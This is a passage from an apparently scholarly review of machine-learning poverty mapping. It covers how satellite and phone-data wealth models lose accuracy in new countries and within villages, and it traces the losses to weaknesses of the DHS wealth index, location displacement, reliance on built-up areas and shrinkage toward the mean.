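| Lower of urban and rural | 0.57 | 0.45 |

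The overall correlation drops by 0.04 in new countries, while the lower of the urban and rural correlations drops by 0.12. The second drop reduces the share of variation that a straight-line fit to the predictions would explain (the squared correlation) from about a third to a fifth. The results also depend on which countries are new. In new countries, the standard deviation across folds was 0.04 for the overall correlation, as large as its drop, and 0.06 for the lower of the urban and rural correlations, half its drop. The evidence of a loss is therefore stronger within urban and rural areas than overall.

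To check whether the new countries were harder to predict, Koh and colleagues trained a model on the same number of clusters, drawn this time from all the countries, including the test countries. In the test countries, the rural correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.60, the urban one from 0.59 to 0.65 and the overall one from 0.78 to 0.83. Accuracy in the original training countries stayed about the same, although each now supplied fewer clusters. The test countries were therefore no harder to predict once the training set included them, and spreading the same number of clusters across more countries worked better than taking more from each of fewer countries.

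Koh and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model may not transfer well to a new country. In Kenya and Uganda, metal roofs indicate richer households and thatched roofs poorer ones, but elsewhere a metal roof may mean something different. Healthy crops can be a sign of rural wealth, but how healthy they look from space also depends on the climate and on what farmers plant. Average wealth also varies by country, from about −0.4 to 0.8 on the dataset's index. Night lights still help in new countries, where removing them lowered the correlation by 0.04 overall and by 0.06 in rural areas.

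*Strategic Transferability in Poverty Map Inference* (Gaebel, 2025) predicted wealth in six sub-Saharan African countries from night lights, population, mobile phone masts and infrastructure. Accuracy in a new country depended strongly on how similar that country was to the training countries. Adding training data from similar countries could improve the predictions, but adding data from dissimilar ones often made them worse.

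Later work on PovertyMap has raised the scores, but they remain lower in new countries than in those included in the training data. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) retuned the standard method. The lower of the urban and rural correlations reached 0.66 in countries included in the training data but only 0.49 in new ones. None of the methods they tried that also learn from unlabelled images did better.

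*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, September 2026) reported an overall correlation of 0.868 in familiar countries and 0.830 in ten held-out ones. The drop is almost the same as in the original benchmark, but the figures come from a single fold. The researchers also used the familiar-country data to choose which version of the model to keep, which tends to make the 0.868 a little too high. They do not report separate urban and rural correlations, so it is unclear whether the larger loss within those groups has shrunk.

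The paper also shows an error that correlation does not measure. Average wealth in the ten held-out countries was −0.049 on the index, but the model's average prediction was 0.115. The difference is about a seventh of the gap between the poorest and richest countries' averages. The model ranked places fairly well but overestimated these countries' average wealth, so a programme that paid every place below a fixed wealth line would probably have paid too few places.

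### Random and spatially separated tests

Koh and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance in new countries than Yeh and colleagues had reported from the same surveys, and attribute the difference to how each team divided the clusters. For tests within countries included in the training data, Yeh and colleagues made sure that no training image overlapped a test image. Koh and colleagues split those clusters at random in their WILDS benchmark, so some test images show ground that also appears in training images. For example, two images 6.72 km wide share 55% of their area if their clusters lie 3 km apart, one due east of the other.

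A model can score well on such a test partly by memorising places. Even without overlapping images, neighbouring places tend to have similar wealth, and Koh and colleagues show that the average difference in wealth between two clusters grows with the distance between them. In the extreme case, a method could ignore the images and give every place the wealth of the nearest surveyed cluster. In a country where northern villages score about 20 and southern ones about 50, this method would do well on a random test, because nearly every held-back village has a surveyed neighbour. But if the survey never reached a western region where villages also score about 20, and the nearest surveyed clusters were in the south, the method would predict about 50 there and be wrong by about 30 points. A network can rely on location in a similar way if it learns to recognise the soil or field patterns of a particular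 region.

Koh and colleagues defend their random split by arguing that memorising becomes a reasonable strategy as surveys label more of a country. That is fair if the map only has to fill the gaps between surveyed villages. Aiken and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy by holding back a random quarter of their clusters. A score from a random split is little guide to accuracy in a district that interviewers could not enter or a country without a survey. The test should hold back whole districts in the first case and whole countries in the second.

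Similarity between neighbours also complicates two results above. When Koh and colleagues added clusters from the test countries to the training set, some of them probably lay close to test clusters. Part of the rise in the rural correlation from 0.46 to 0.60 may therefore come from nearby examples rather than from what the model learned about the country as a whole. The formula for a group's error treats each example as an independent draw from its group, but a model learns less about a country's rural areas from a hundred villages in one district than from a hundred spread across the country. Error is therefore likely to fall more slowly than the formula predicts when new clusters lie next to old ones.

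Holding back whole countries for testing keeps training places away from test places, except near borders, but it still tests a model only where surveys exist. All 23 countries in PovertyMap had a DHS survey between 2009 and 2016. Countries where war or cost has prevented any survey may differ more from the training countries than the training countries differ from one another. If so, scores on held-back countries may overstate how well the model predicts in countries without surveys.

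## Why the same model errs differently in towns and villages

A model trained on equal numbers of urban and rural clusters from every district would still make different errors in towns and villages. The wealth index records urban possessions in more detail than rural ones, and the DHS publishes less accurate locations for villages than for urban neighbourhoods. Satellite images show more clearly how built-up a place is than how rich its people are. Any model that minimises squared error also pulls its predictions towards the average, an effect called shrinkage, so poor places look richer than they are. Predictions are not always worse for villages, however, and the accuracy figures in the next section vary by country.

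### What the wealth index misses in villages

A farming family may keep most of its savings in cattle or land. Rutstein (2008), in *The DHS Wealth Index*, discusses the criticism that the index was too urban because it ignored such savings. The index counted services such as electricity, piped water and sewers, which reach few villages, and goods such as refrigerators, which are of little use without electricity. Two village households with the same hut and well could therefore get the same score even if one owned thirty cattle.

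In Bolivia's 2003 survey, for example, the national average score was close to zero, but urban people averaged 0.61 and rural people −0.93. The standard deviation was 0.78 in urban areas and 0.58 in rural ones, where scores bunched near the bottom. The second-poorest fifth of rural people fell within a band only 0.20 wide, compared with 0.45 for the urban equivalent.

A narrow spread of labels lowers R-squared even when the errors are no larger. Suppose a model's squared errors average 0.20 in both urban and rural areas. The variance of the labels is 0.78², or 0.61, in urban areas and 0.58², or 0.34, in rural ones. R-squared is then 1 − 0.20/0.61 = 0.67 for urban households and 1 − 0.20/0.34 = 0.41 for rural ones. Cluster averages vary less than single households, so the figures for a real wealth map would differ, but a low rural R-squared can still reflect a narrow spread of labels as well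 as bad predictions.

Some of the bunching may be real, since villagers may be more alike. But asking about farm wealth does not necessarily fix the index. In the *Journal of Global Health* (2021), Martel, Mbofana and Cousens recalculated the index for a 2008 survey of Mozambique with animals and land included. A television got a weight of 0.271, while chickens and farmland each got −0.025 and goats −0.006, so buying goats would have slightly lowered a farmer's score. The weights reflect the main way households differ, which in Mozambique was between houses with electricity and cement walls and houses with thatched roofs and wood fires. Households in thatched houses are more likely to own goats, so goats count as a sign of poverty. A separate pattern captured farm wealth, with large weights for carts and livestock, but it came third in the analysis and the DHS index uses only the first.

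Rutstein's proposed solution was to build separate urban and rural indexes, each with its own list of assets, and convert both to the national scale by regression. For Bolivia the conversion was

national score = 0.609 + 0.761 × urban score

national score = −0.933 + 0.551 × rural score

The new index can rank villages in a better order, but rural scores stay at least as bunched as they were on the national index, because regression predictions never vary more than the values they are fitted to. In Bolivia, the combined index was almost the same as the original, explaining 98% of its variation.

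DHS reports have used a combined index of this kind since 2011, but Martel and colleagues found that it still put 91% of Kampala's people and 99% of Addis Ababa's in the richest fifth of their countries. Rutstein had argued that even poor townspeople are usually better off than most villagers. Spending data from Ethiopia partly support both views. They place 64% of Addis Ababa's people in the richest fifth, far below 99% but more than three times the national share. Martel and colleagues' alternative, which adds a second pattern that gives weight to livestock, puts 84% there.

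A better formula may not solve the rural problem. *The wealth index as a measure of socio-economic position*, a study of Malawi from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, found that the index agreed less well with household spending in rural areas than in urban ones. Separate indexes for each made little difference, and other ways of building the index and a longer list of assets did not improve the agreement. In *An Agricultural Wealth Index for Multidimensional Wealth Assessments*, Hackman, Hruschka and Vizireanu (2021) propose adding a second index that measures success in farming. I find this more convincing than another single scale, because a family can do well in farming while owning little that the usual index counts.

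A wealth map can contain errors that the usual tests cannot detect. If the wealth index does not reflect livestock, a model could predict it perfectly in every village and still miss the difference between a village with large herds and one with none. Analysts test the model against the same index, so it would still get a perfect score.

### Less accurate locations for villages

The DHS shifts each cluster's published location in a random direction. According to *Spatial fusion of DHS and MICS surveys with jittered and geomasked locations* (2024), every distance up to a limit is equally likely, and the limit is 2 km for urban clusters, 5 km for 99% of rural clusters, and 10 km for the other 1%. The published point must also stay within the cluster's district, or within its region in surveys before 2008. Ignoring those boundaries, the average shift is 1 km for urban clusters and about 2.5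 km for rural ones. Rural clusters are shifted further because villages lie far apart, so a small shift could reveal which village the interviewers visited.

Whether displacement puts a cluster's true centre outside its training image depends on the image's size. Yeh and colleagues' images extend 3.36 km from the published point to each side. An urban cluster's published point is at most 2 km from its true centre, so the centre is always in the image. A rural cluster's true centre falls outside the image if the displacement is more than 3.36 km due east, or more than 4.75 km diagonally. Averaged over all directions, this happens to about a quarter of rural clusters, or somewhat fewer once the boundary rule is taken into account.

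If a quarter of rural images were unrelated to the wealth of the villages they are supposed to show, and the rest were accurate, the correlation between an image feature and wealth would fall to three-quarters of its value with fully accurate images. A feature that could have explained 40% of the variation in wealth among villages would then explain 0.75² × 40%, or about 23%. The real loss is likely to be smaller, because land a few kilometres from a village usually looks much like the land immediately around the village.

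Moving a survey cluster's published location even slightly can cause large errors where a town ends abruptly. *Modeling Urban/Rural Fractions in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2022) shows an urban cluster in Blantyre, Malawi, whose published location is in the mountains. The survey answers still come from city households, so a model that uses a small image around that point would learn to associate a mountainside with urban wealth.

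Studies of this noise disagree mainly because they use maps with different levels of detail. Michler, Josephson and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Protection, Measurement Error, and the Integration of Remote Sensing*, had rare access to the true coordinates of the World Bank's household surveys because two of the team worked there. They matched farm households in six African countries to nine weather datasets, using ten versions of each location. To guard against bias, the colleagues who ran the analysis did not know which version was which. The usual displacement had little or no effect on the estimated link between weather and farm output, because most weather maps are so coarse that a household moved by a few kilometres tends to stay in the same square. Results from some of the finer weather maps were more sensitive to displacement. The pixels in Yeh and colleagues' images are only 30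 m wide, so the overall result for weather does not carry over to them.

Altay, Paige and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Jittering on Raster- and Distance-based Geostatistical Analyses of DHS Data*, used more detailed maps, with squares of 250 m to 1 km, to predict the share of Nigerian women who had finished secondary school. The maps showed population, travel time and other conditions. Nobody outside the survey programme has the true coordinates, so they simulated a survey modelled on Nigeria's 2018 DHS and set the true locations themselves. Ignoring the displacement weakened the estimated relationships and made predictions worse. Averaging each map over a window 5 km wide, a common remedy, did not help as much as modelling the displacement directly. MOSAIKS-based wealth maps may have the same problem, because they also average image features over the area around each published point.

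Pettersson and Daoud (2025), in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, tried to correct for displacement within a wealth model. Their data covered about 16,600 clusters in 25 African countries, with image features that described only the ground within 500 m of a point. Displacement is a serious problem at that scale because only about one rural cluster in ten moves less than 500 m. They listed the known settlements that could be each cluster's true location and spread the cluster's wealth label across them, giving more weight to likelier ones. This correction lowered R-squared from 0.546 to 0.465.

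They suggest that their list of settlements was incomplete and that they should have given more weight to larger settlements, which surveys are more likely to sample. I would add a third reason, which is that their formula treats every location within 5 km of a rural point as equally likely. Under the DHS rule, a spot 1 km away is four times as likely to be the true location as a spot of the same size 4 km away, because each distance is equally likely and the circle at 1 km is a quarter as long. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a correction with the right weights could achieve. Another version, which kept each label at its published point and gave the model the surrounding settlements as context, reached 0.569, but the gain was smaller than the variation between test folds.

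Displacement also adds to a model's measured error, because held-back clusters are paired with images of the wrong place too. When analysts run the finished model on a grid, each square has the correct image. Rural predictions may therefore be somewhat better than rural test scores suggest, although the relationship the model learned in training is still too weak.

### Images show how built-up a place is

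Even with perfect labels and locations, a model can only use differences that are visible in satellite images. Aiken and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between places' MOSAIKS features, which are about 4,000 numbers for each place. On average, two rural places had much more similar features than two urban places, or than an urban and a rural place. A model therefore has smaller differences to use when it tries to tell a poor village from a richer one.

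Rural places look more alike in the data partly because of how the features are computed. The features for a DHS cluster are averages over image tiles about 1 km wide, covering a circle with a radius of 2 km in urban areas and 5 km in rural ones. Rural clusters therefore average over more tiles, which evens out the differences between them. When Aiken and colleagues repeated the comparison with one tile per place, rural places were still the most alike. They also point out that averaging may describe a rural area more precisely, so similar features do not by themselves show that villages are harder to predict.

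Across the ten countries, two combinations of features accounted for 90 to 98% of the variation in the 4,000 numbers, and in many countries they clearly separated urban from rural places. The remaining variation could still hold information about wealth. But a model needs large coefficients to use combinations that hardly vary, and ridge regression penalizes large coefficients.

Aiken and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a place was urban, then checked how well its predictions tracked wealth. The table gives rank correlations with surveyed wealth for five of their countries.

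| Country | Predicted wealth | Predicted chance of being urban | Official urban or rural tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

In Honduras and Peru, a model trained to identify urban places, without any wealth data, ranked places by wealth almost as well as a model trained to predict wealth. In Nigeria, the predicted chance of being urban tracked wealth better than the official urban or rural tag did, probably because it grades places by how built-up they look, while the tag has only two values. India is the exception in this table. The wealth model did far better there than the urban model, so the Indian images must show something about wealth besides buildings. The claim that wealth models mostly detect towns is therefore strong only for countries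 where towns are rich and villages are poor. Even in Honduras, similar scores do not prove that the wealth model relies on the same features as the urban one.

A hypothetical country shows how much of the variation in wealth a model can explain by detecting towns alone. Half of the country's places are urban, with average wealth of +0.8, and half are rural, with an average of −0.8. The variance within each group is 0.36. Each group's average lies 0.8 from the national average of zero, so the variance between groups is 0.8² = 0.64 and the total variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

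A model whose only input is "urban" or "rural" predicts +0.8 for every urban place and −0.8 for every rural one. Its average squared error is the variance within the groups, 0.36, and the total variance is 1, so its R-squared is 1 − 0.36/1 = 0.64, well within the range of published wealth maps. Among rural places alone, however, its R-squared is zero, because it predicts the rural average for every village and so can't be used to tell which of two villages is poorer. Its R-squared is also zero among urban places alone.

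Bolivia's 2003 survey is close to this example. About 63% of the people in it were urban, and average wealth differed by 1.54 between urban and rural areas. The variance due to that gap is 0.63 × 0.37 × 1.54² = 0.55, out of a total of 1.06, so whether a household was urban or rural explains 52% of the variation in wealth. The share would be higher for clusters, because averaging over households removes some of the variation within urban and rural areas but not the gap between them.

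A model that also detects some differences within each group gains surprisingly little in its overall score. In the invented country,

overall R-squared = 0.64 + 0.36 × R-squared within groups

provided that the model gets both group averages right and does equally well in both groups. An overall score of 0.75, near the top of the published range, then corresponds to only 0.31 within towns and within villages.

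When a model relies on how built-up a place is, it hides poor people in towns most of all. An urban neighbourhood with true wealth of −0.4 is poorer than a village at +0.4, but a model that can only tell towns from villages predicts +0.8 for the neighbourhood and −0.8 for the village. It ranks the poorer place as richer, and more data on whether places are built-up would not correct this error.

### Why predictions lie closer to the average

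Shrinkage comes from how models are trained and would occur even if the survey were perfect. Suppose ten places look identical in satellite images, but five have wealth of 20 and five have wealth of 40. The model must predict the same value for all ten. Predicting either 20 or 40 gives an average squared error of 200. Predicting 30 gives 100, the lowest possible, although no place has wealth of 30.

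The same reasoning holds in general. Let y be a place's true wealth and x its image, and write E[y|x] for the average wealth of all places with that image. If the model predicts f for these places, its average squared error is

Var(y|x) + (E[y|x] − f)²

The expected squared error for places with the same image x has two parts. The first is the variance in their wealth y, which the model cannot change. The second is zero only if the prediction f equals their average wealth, E[y|x]. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore pushes its predictions towards the average wealth of places that look alike.

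The total variance in wealth splits in a similar way:

Var(y) = Var(E[y|x]) + average of Var(y|x)

For a model that reaches this ideal, the first term on the right is the variance of its predictions, and R-squared is that term's share of the total variance. If R-squared is 0.6 and true wealth has a variance of 1, the predictions have a variance of 0.6. Their standard deviation is √0.6, or about 0.77, compared with 1 for true wealth.

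The remaining errors have no correlation with the predictions, because otherwise the model could have used that pattern to reduce them. The covariance of predicted and true wealth, which measures how far they move together, is therefore equal to the variance of the predictions. A straight line that gives predicted wealth for each level of true wealth has a slope of

Cov(predicted, true) ÷ Var(true) = 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6

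If the relationship is roughly linear, places one standard deviation above or below average get predictions about 0.6 standard deviations from average in the same direction.

In another sense these predictions are correct, because among all places predicted to be 0.6 below average, mean true wealth is also 0.6 below average. The bias appears only when one looks at the predictions for places that are truly poor, as a programme that wants to reach the poor has to do.

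African data come close to this pattern. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained neural networks on about 69,000 clusters in 30 countries. R-squared was between 0.74 and 0.76, and the slope of predicted on true wealth averaged 0.79, slightly above what the derivation gives for an ideal model. On their 100-point index, a place 20 points below average would typically be predicted to be about 16 points below, making it look about 4 points too rich. Averaging the predictions over districts raised the slope only to 0.83. Averaging cancels random errors, but most villages in a poor district look too rich, so the district average is also too high.

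### When shrinkage becomes an urban-rural bias

Shrinkage does not always make villages as a group look richer. In the invented country, the model that distinguished every village from every town predicted −0.8 for rural places, their exact average. It overestimated the poorer villages and underestimated the richer ones, and the errors cancelled out.

The group bias appears when some villages look like towns in the images and some towns look like villages. Suppose this is true of one in ten of each, and the images show only whether a place looks urban or rural. Places that look rural have average wealth of 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.64, so the model predicts −0.64 for all of them and +0.64 for places that look urban. The average prediction for villages is then 0.9 × (−0.64) + 0.1 × 0.64 = −0.51, which is 0.29 too high. The average for towns is 0.29 too low, and the national average is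 still correct.

Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, found that their models for East Africa overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in richer, urban ones. Methods that let the relationships between predictors and welfare vary from place to place improved overall accuracy, but helped only marginally where the models had done worst.

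The group bias disappears from the training data if a linear model also gets the true urban or rural label. Such a model might be

predicted wealth = a + b × rural + c × image feature

where "rural" is 1 for a village and 0 for a town. Increasing b slightly raises the prediction for every village and leaves the towns unchanged. If villages' predictions were too low on average, this would reduce the total squared error, and if they were too high, decreasing b would do so. At the best value of b, the rural errors must therefore add up to zero. The constant a makes all the errors add up to zero in the same way, so the urban errors do too.

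If ridge regression penalizes b along with the other coefficients, the rural errors (surveyed minus predicted wealth) add up to λ × b instead of zero. With 500 rural clusters, a penalty λ of 50 and b equal to −1.2, rural predictions are too high by 50 × 1.2 ÷ 500 = 0.12 on average. Analysts can avoid this by leaving b out of the penalty.

The map also needs a correct urban or rural label for every place it covers, including places that no survey has visited. Guessing the label from the images the model already uses does not help, because the guess adds no new information. Even a correct label balances the errors in new places only if those places resemble the surveyed ones.

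Predictions still shrink toward the average within each group. Suppose the model in the invented country is given the true urban or rural label and also explains 30% of the variation among villages. A village with wealth of −1.4 is 0.6 below the rural average, but the model typically places it only 0.18 below, at −0.98. The rural average is now correct, but the poorest villages still look much less poor than they are.

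## Measured urban and rural errors across countries

If wealth models mainly detect towns and pull predictions towards the average, their maps should rank places less accurately within urban or rural areas alone than across a whole country, and should overestimate the wealth of villages. Aiken and colleagues tested both expectations in the first systematic comparison across countries. Earlier studies had looked at one country or, as Yeh and colleagues did, at a pooled set of African countries.

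### Ten countries and one method

Of the ten countries, only the United States is high-income. For Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, the researchers used DHS clusters from surveys conducted between 2010 and 2018. For Mexico, they used an asset index for municipalities; for India, consumption per person in villages and towns; and for the United States, average household income in large survey areas.

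The study calls all of these measures "wealth" and rescales each one to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one within its country. An error of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for that country, whether the measure is assets or income. India's consumption figures are themselves estimates from a statistical model, so the Indian scores partly measure how closely two models' estimates match. India also had 522,344 rural units and only 3,524 urban ones. The researchers merged small neighbouring rural units to reduce the rural total to 59,832, but the Indian sample was still 94% rural.

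The rest of the method was the same in all ten countries. The researchers took MOSAIKS features from 2019 images, trained a separate ridge regression for each country and averaged the results over the 100 random splits described earlier, each of which held back a quarter of the places. The repetition matters because some samples are small. In the Philippines, R-squared averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.09 across splits, so a single split could easily have given 0.38 or 0.56. But averaging does not remove the uncertainty in the survey itself, because all 100 splits reuse the same 1,213 clusters.

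### Accuracy within towns and within villages

The rank correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places. In every country, the correlation for at least one of the two groups was more than 0.09 below the national figure.

These correlations are easier to judge when converted to the chance of correctly picking the poorer of two places, which is 50% for a random guess. If wealth and predictions jointly follow a normal distribution, a ministry using the map to compare two villages would pick the poorer one 64% of the time at the lowest rural correlation, 0.40, and 81% of the time at the highest, 0.82. The range is 68 to 77% for urban places and 76 to 82% nationally.

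The next table lists the countries by the rural share of their sample. The share of variation in wealth that the urban or rural tag "explains" is the share that the difference between the urban and rural averages accounts for. It equals the square of the correlation between wealth and the tag.

| Country | Places | Rural share | R-squared of the model | Explained by the tag alone | Harder group to rank |
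|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 4,868 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.59 | Rural |
| Peru | 1,131 | 39% | 0.69 | 0.59 | Rural |
| United States | 2,331 | 42% | 0.49 | 0.08 | Rural |
| Mexico | 2,446 | 56% | 0.66 | 0.26 | Urban |
| Honduras | 1,128 | 56% | 0.66 | 0.58 | Urban |
| Indonesia | 1,319 | 58% | 0.58 | 0.52 | Urban |
| Nigeria | 1,359 | 59% | 0.65 | 0.32 | Urban |
| Kenya | 1,585 | 61% | 0.58 | 0.35 | Urban |
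| Philippines | 1,213 | 64% | 0.47 | 0.28 | Urban |
| India | 63,356 | 94% | 0.52 | 0.12 | Urban |

The satellite model has an R-squared of 0.66 in both Honduras and Mexico, but it improves on urban status alone much more in Mexico. In Honduras, knowing only which places are urban explains 0.58 of the variation, and the model reduces the remaining squared error from 0.42 to 0.34, or about a fifth. In Mexico, it reduces that error from 0.74 to 0.34, or more than half. The reduction is smallest in Indonesia, at about 13%. Aiken and colleagues found that national accuracy tended to be higher where wealth and urban status were more closely correlated, but that this trend disappeared, and possibly reversed, within towns and within villages. High national accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a map will work for a rural-only programme.

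Each random split gave the training and test places the same mix of towns and villages, apart from chance differences, so the study shows unequal accuracy but does not test unequal coverage. In its table, however, the type of place that was the minority in a country's sample was harder to rank. The minority was rural in three countries and urban in seven.

Scarcity of training examples is only one possible reason that one group is harder to predict. Colombia's model trained on about 1,100 rural clusters and Honduras's on 475, yet rural places were the harder group in Colombia and urban places were in Honduras. The spread of wealth within each group may matter more. In a mostly urban country, the urban places probably cover much of the range from poor to rich, which makes them easier to rank, while the few rural places bunch near the bottom. To separate the two explanations, researchers would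 have to change only the rural share of the training data, keeping the test places and the total number of training places fixed.

### Errors in level and errors in order

A correlation does not show whether a model treats villages as richer or poorer than they are. Aiken and colleagues therefore also measured two average errors for each group:

signed error = predicted wealth − surveyed wealth

rank error = predicted rank − surveyed rank

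Rank 1 is the poorest place, and a positive value of either measure means that a place looks richer than it is. The two measures can have opposite signs, as in this example of six invented places.

| Place | Surveyed wealth | Predicted wealth | Signed error | Surveyed rank | Predicted rank | Rank error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village 1 | 10 | 25 | +15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Village 2 | 20 | 30 | +10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
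| Village 3 | 50 | 35 | −15 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Town 1 | 30 | 45 | +15 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Town 2 | 60 | 50 | −10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Town 3 | 70 | 55 | −15 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The villages' average signed error is +3.3, so the model overestimates their wealth on average. But their average rank error is −0.33, because the model ranks the richest village below the poorest town. A programme that pays everyone under a fixed wealth line would tend to miss villages, whereas one that pays the poorest half of places would pay all three villages and miss the poorest town.

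In the real data, the signed errors had the same direction across the countries, with rural wealth too high and urban wealth too low. This is what shrinkage would produce, since urban places were richer on average in all ten. The rank errors varied:

| Rural places ranked | Countries |
|---|---|
| Too rich | Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico, Peru |
| Too poor | Nigeria, Philippines, United States |
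| No significant difference from urban places | Honduras, Indonesia |

Each group's average error was small compared with the errors for single places. When the researchers shifted the predictions to correct each group's average, a remedy covered in a later section, R-squared rose by at most 0.02. Since wealth has a variance of one, the average squared error fell by the same amount. If the groups are equal in size and the shift removed all the bias, each group's average error was at most √0.02, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The typical error for a single place, √(1 − R²), was between 0.55 and 0.73 standard deviations.

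When urban and rural groups differ greatly in size, a larger bias can have little effect on R-squared. In India, about one place in 18 is urban, so correcting an average urban error of more than half a standard deviation would raise R-squared by only 0.02. Group size also affects rank errors, which add up to zero over all places because every place that moves up the ranking pushes others down. If India's rural places rank one position too high on average, its urban places must rank about 17 positions too low.

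### The comparison with random noise

Villages may rank too high simply because predictions are inaccurate. The poorest place in a country can only move up the ranking and the richest can only move down, so errors of any kind tend to raise the rank of a poor group. To find out how much of the bias comes from this, Aiken and colleagues made a second set of estimates by adding random noise to each place's surveyed wealth, with a variance equal to the satellite model's average squared error in that country.

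The noise does not depend on whether a place is a town or a village. If villages have different rank errors under noisy wealth than under satellite predictions, the difference must come from the pattern of the satellite model's errors and not just from its mean squared error.

In most countries, both the satellite predictions and the noisy wealth data ranked rural places too high, and the noisy data usually did so by more. In the United States and the Philippines, the noisy data ranked rural places too high but the satellite predictions ranked them too low. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's reliance on how built-up a place is, which makes poor towns look rich and so pushes villages down the ranking. In most of the other countries, the same reliance probably offsets part of the ordinary error that pushes rural places up.

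The two sets match in squared error but not in how well they rank places overall. Adding noise with a variance of 1 − R² to wealth with a variance of one gives a correlation with the original of

1 ÷ √(2 − R²)

This is 0.86 for Honduras, compared with 0.82 for the satellite predictions, and 0.81 for the Philippines, compared with 0.70. The noisy wealth is therefore closer to the truth overall, yet it usually ranks villages too high by a larger margin. This strengthens the researchers' argument, because greater accuracy cannot explain why the satellite predictions have less of this bias.

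The comparison is much less informative about signed errors. Random noise averages to zero in each group, so noisy wealth has no signed error for towns or villages, whereas predictions that shrink towards the average have signed errors for both. A fairer test of levels would first shrink the noisy wealth by the same proportion everywhere, which would leave its ranking unchanged.

Nigeria fits the explanation less well. Its rural places are ranked too poor on average, as in the Philippines, but the researchers group it with the countries where shrinkage is the main influence. They base that grouping on a simulated aid programme, whose results depend on errors around the poorest fifth of places, whereas the average rank error covers every village.

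### East Africa and unsurveyed areas

Random splits mostly test how well a map predicts conditions between surveyed places. Ru and colleagues tested how models extrapolate to unsurveyed areas in their East African study, first released as an Asian Development Bank working paper in September 2025. The models overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas, as described earlier, and in places that depend on a single economic sector. They tended to underestimate it in diversified economies.

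These errors run in the same direction as the signed errors in the ten-country study. The three kinds of overestimated place probably overlap, because a district that depends almost entirely on farming is likely to be both rural and poor. A model that shrinks its predictions toward the mean will overestimate any group of places that is poorer than average. Showing that dependence on one sector matters in itself would require comparing single-sector and diversified places with the same true welfare.

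Ru and colleagues also tested whether spatial models could remove these biases. An ordinary regression uses the same coefficients everywhere, so a road or a bright light at night adds the same amount to predicted wealth in every district. Geographically weighted regression, a standard spatial method, instead finds separate coefficients for each location s by minimising

Σ wᵢ(s) × (surveyed wealthᵢ − predicted wealthᵢ)²

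The weight wᵢ(s) is larger for surveyed clusters closer to s, so night lights can count for more in a farming region, where few places have electricity, than in a city, where nearly all do.

These spatial models barely helped in the areas where models usually do worst. They learn from nearby clusters, so they have little data to use where there are none. In an unsurveyed district, the largest weights go to clusters outside it, and the coefficients describe its neighbours. Spatial models that minimise squared error also shrink their predictions towards the mean.

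Ru and colleagues conclude that mapping needs more representative training data and better satellite indicators, especially for poor and rural regions. The spatial models' weak results could come from either a lack of nearby training examples or images that show too little of what separates poor villages from less poor ones.

### Other results from 2025 and 2026

Phone records have this problem too. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, linked household surveys to phone companies' records of calls, texts, mobile data and mobile money. They predicted the assets of individual phone users, so their results concern people instead of places. Two of their four samples were nationally representative, with 773 people in Côte d'Ivoire and 4,345 in Togo.

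The correlation between predicted and surveyed assets was 0.44 to 0.60 in the national samples, 0.33 to 0.51 with urban people only, and 0.32 to 0.37 with rural people only. Each range covers two countries, so the country with the urban correlation of 0.51 had a rural correlation of at most 0.37. In the other country, the urban and rural correlations differed by at most 0.04.

Part of the drop from the national figures may come from smaller samples. Accuracy in the study rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people, and the sample from Côte d'Ivoire was smaller than that even before it was split into urban and rural groups. The figures also leave out people without phones, whom such a model cannot assess. The phone study by Aiken and colleagues compared urban and rural people only on assets. It also predicted food security and mental health, but only weakly, with correlations no higher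 than 0.17 for food security and 0.23 for mental health in any country.

In Sri Lanka, by contrast, predicted poverty rankings were more accurate in rural areas than in urban ones. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) used phone records and satellite data to rank the country's smallest administrative areas. Across 200 repetitions that kept areas from the same larger division together, the average rank correlation was 0.756 in rural areas and 0.516 in urban ones. The study measured poverty with a principal-component score, and all 1,925 areas below its training threshold were rural.

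Urban scores in Sri Lanka also covered a narrow range, which could lower the urban correlation even if the errors were no larger. The study does not identify the cause. According to the study, the lack of urban areas below the threshold does not mean that cities have no poverty, because the score may not capture deprivation there.

In the PovertyMap test described earlier, which pooled 23 African countries, the correlation was lower in rural areas than in urban ones, both in countries the model was trained on and in new ones. Aiken and colleagues, however, found urban areas harder to predict in Kenya and Nigeria. The studies used different models and correlation measures, and pooling may raise the urban correlation more than the rural one if urban wealth varies more between countries than rural wealth does.

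The headline scores of some of the largest recent maps combine towns and villages, so they do not show how errors differ between the two. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, trained a model on 42,993 clusters from 34 African countries and reached an R-squared of 0.63. A pooled score like this also partly reflects how well the model distinguishes richer countries from poorer ones. Differences between countries make up about a fifth of wealth inequality on Zheng and colleagues' maps.

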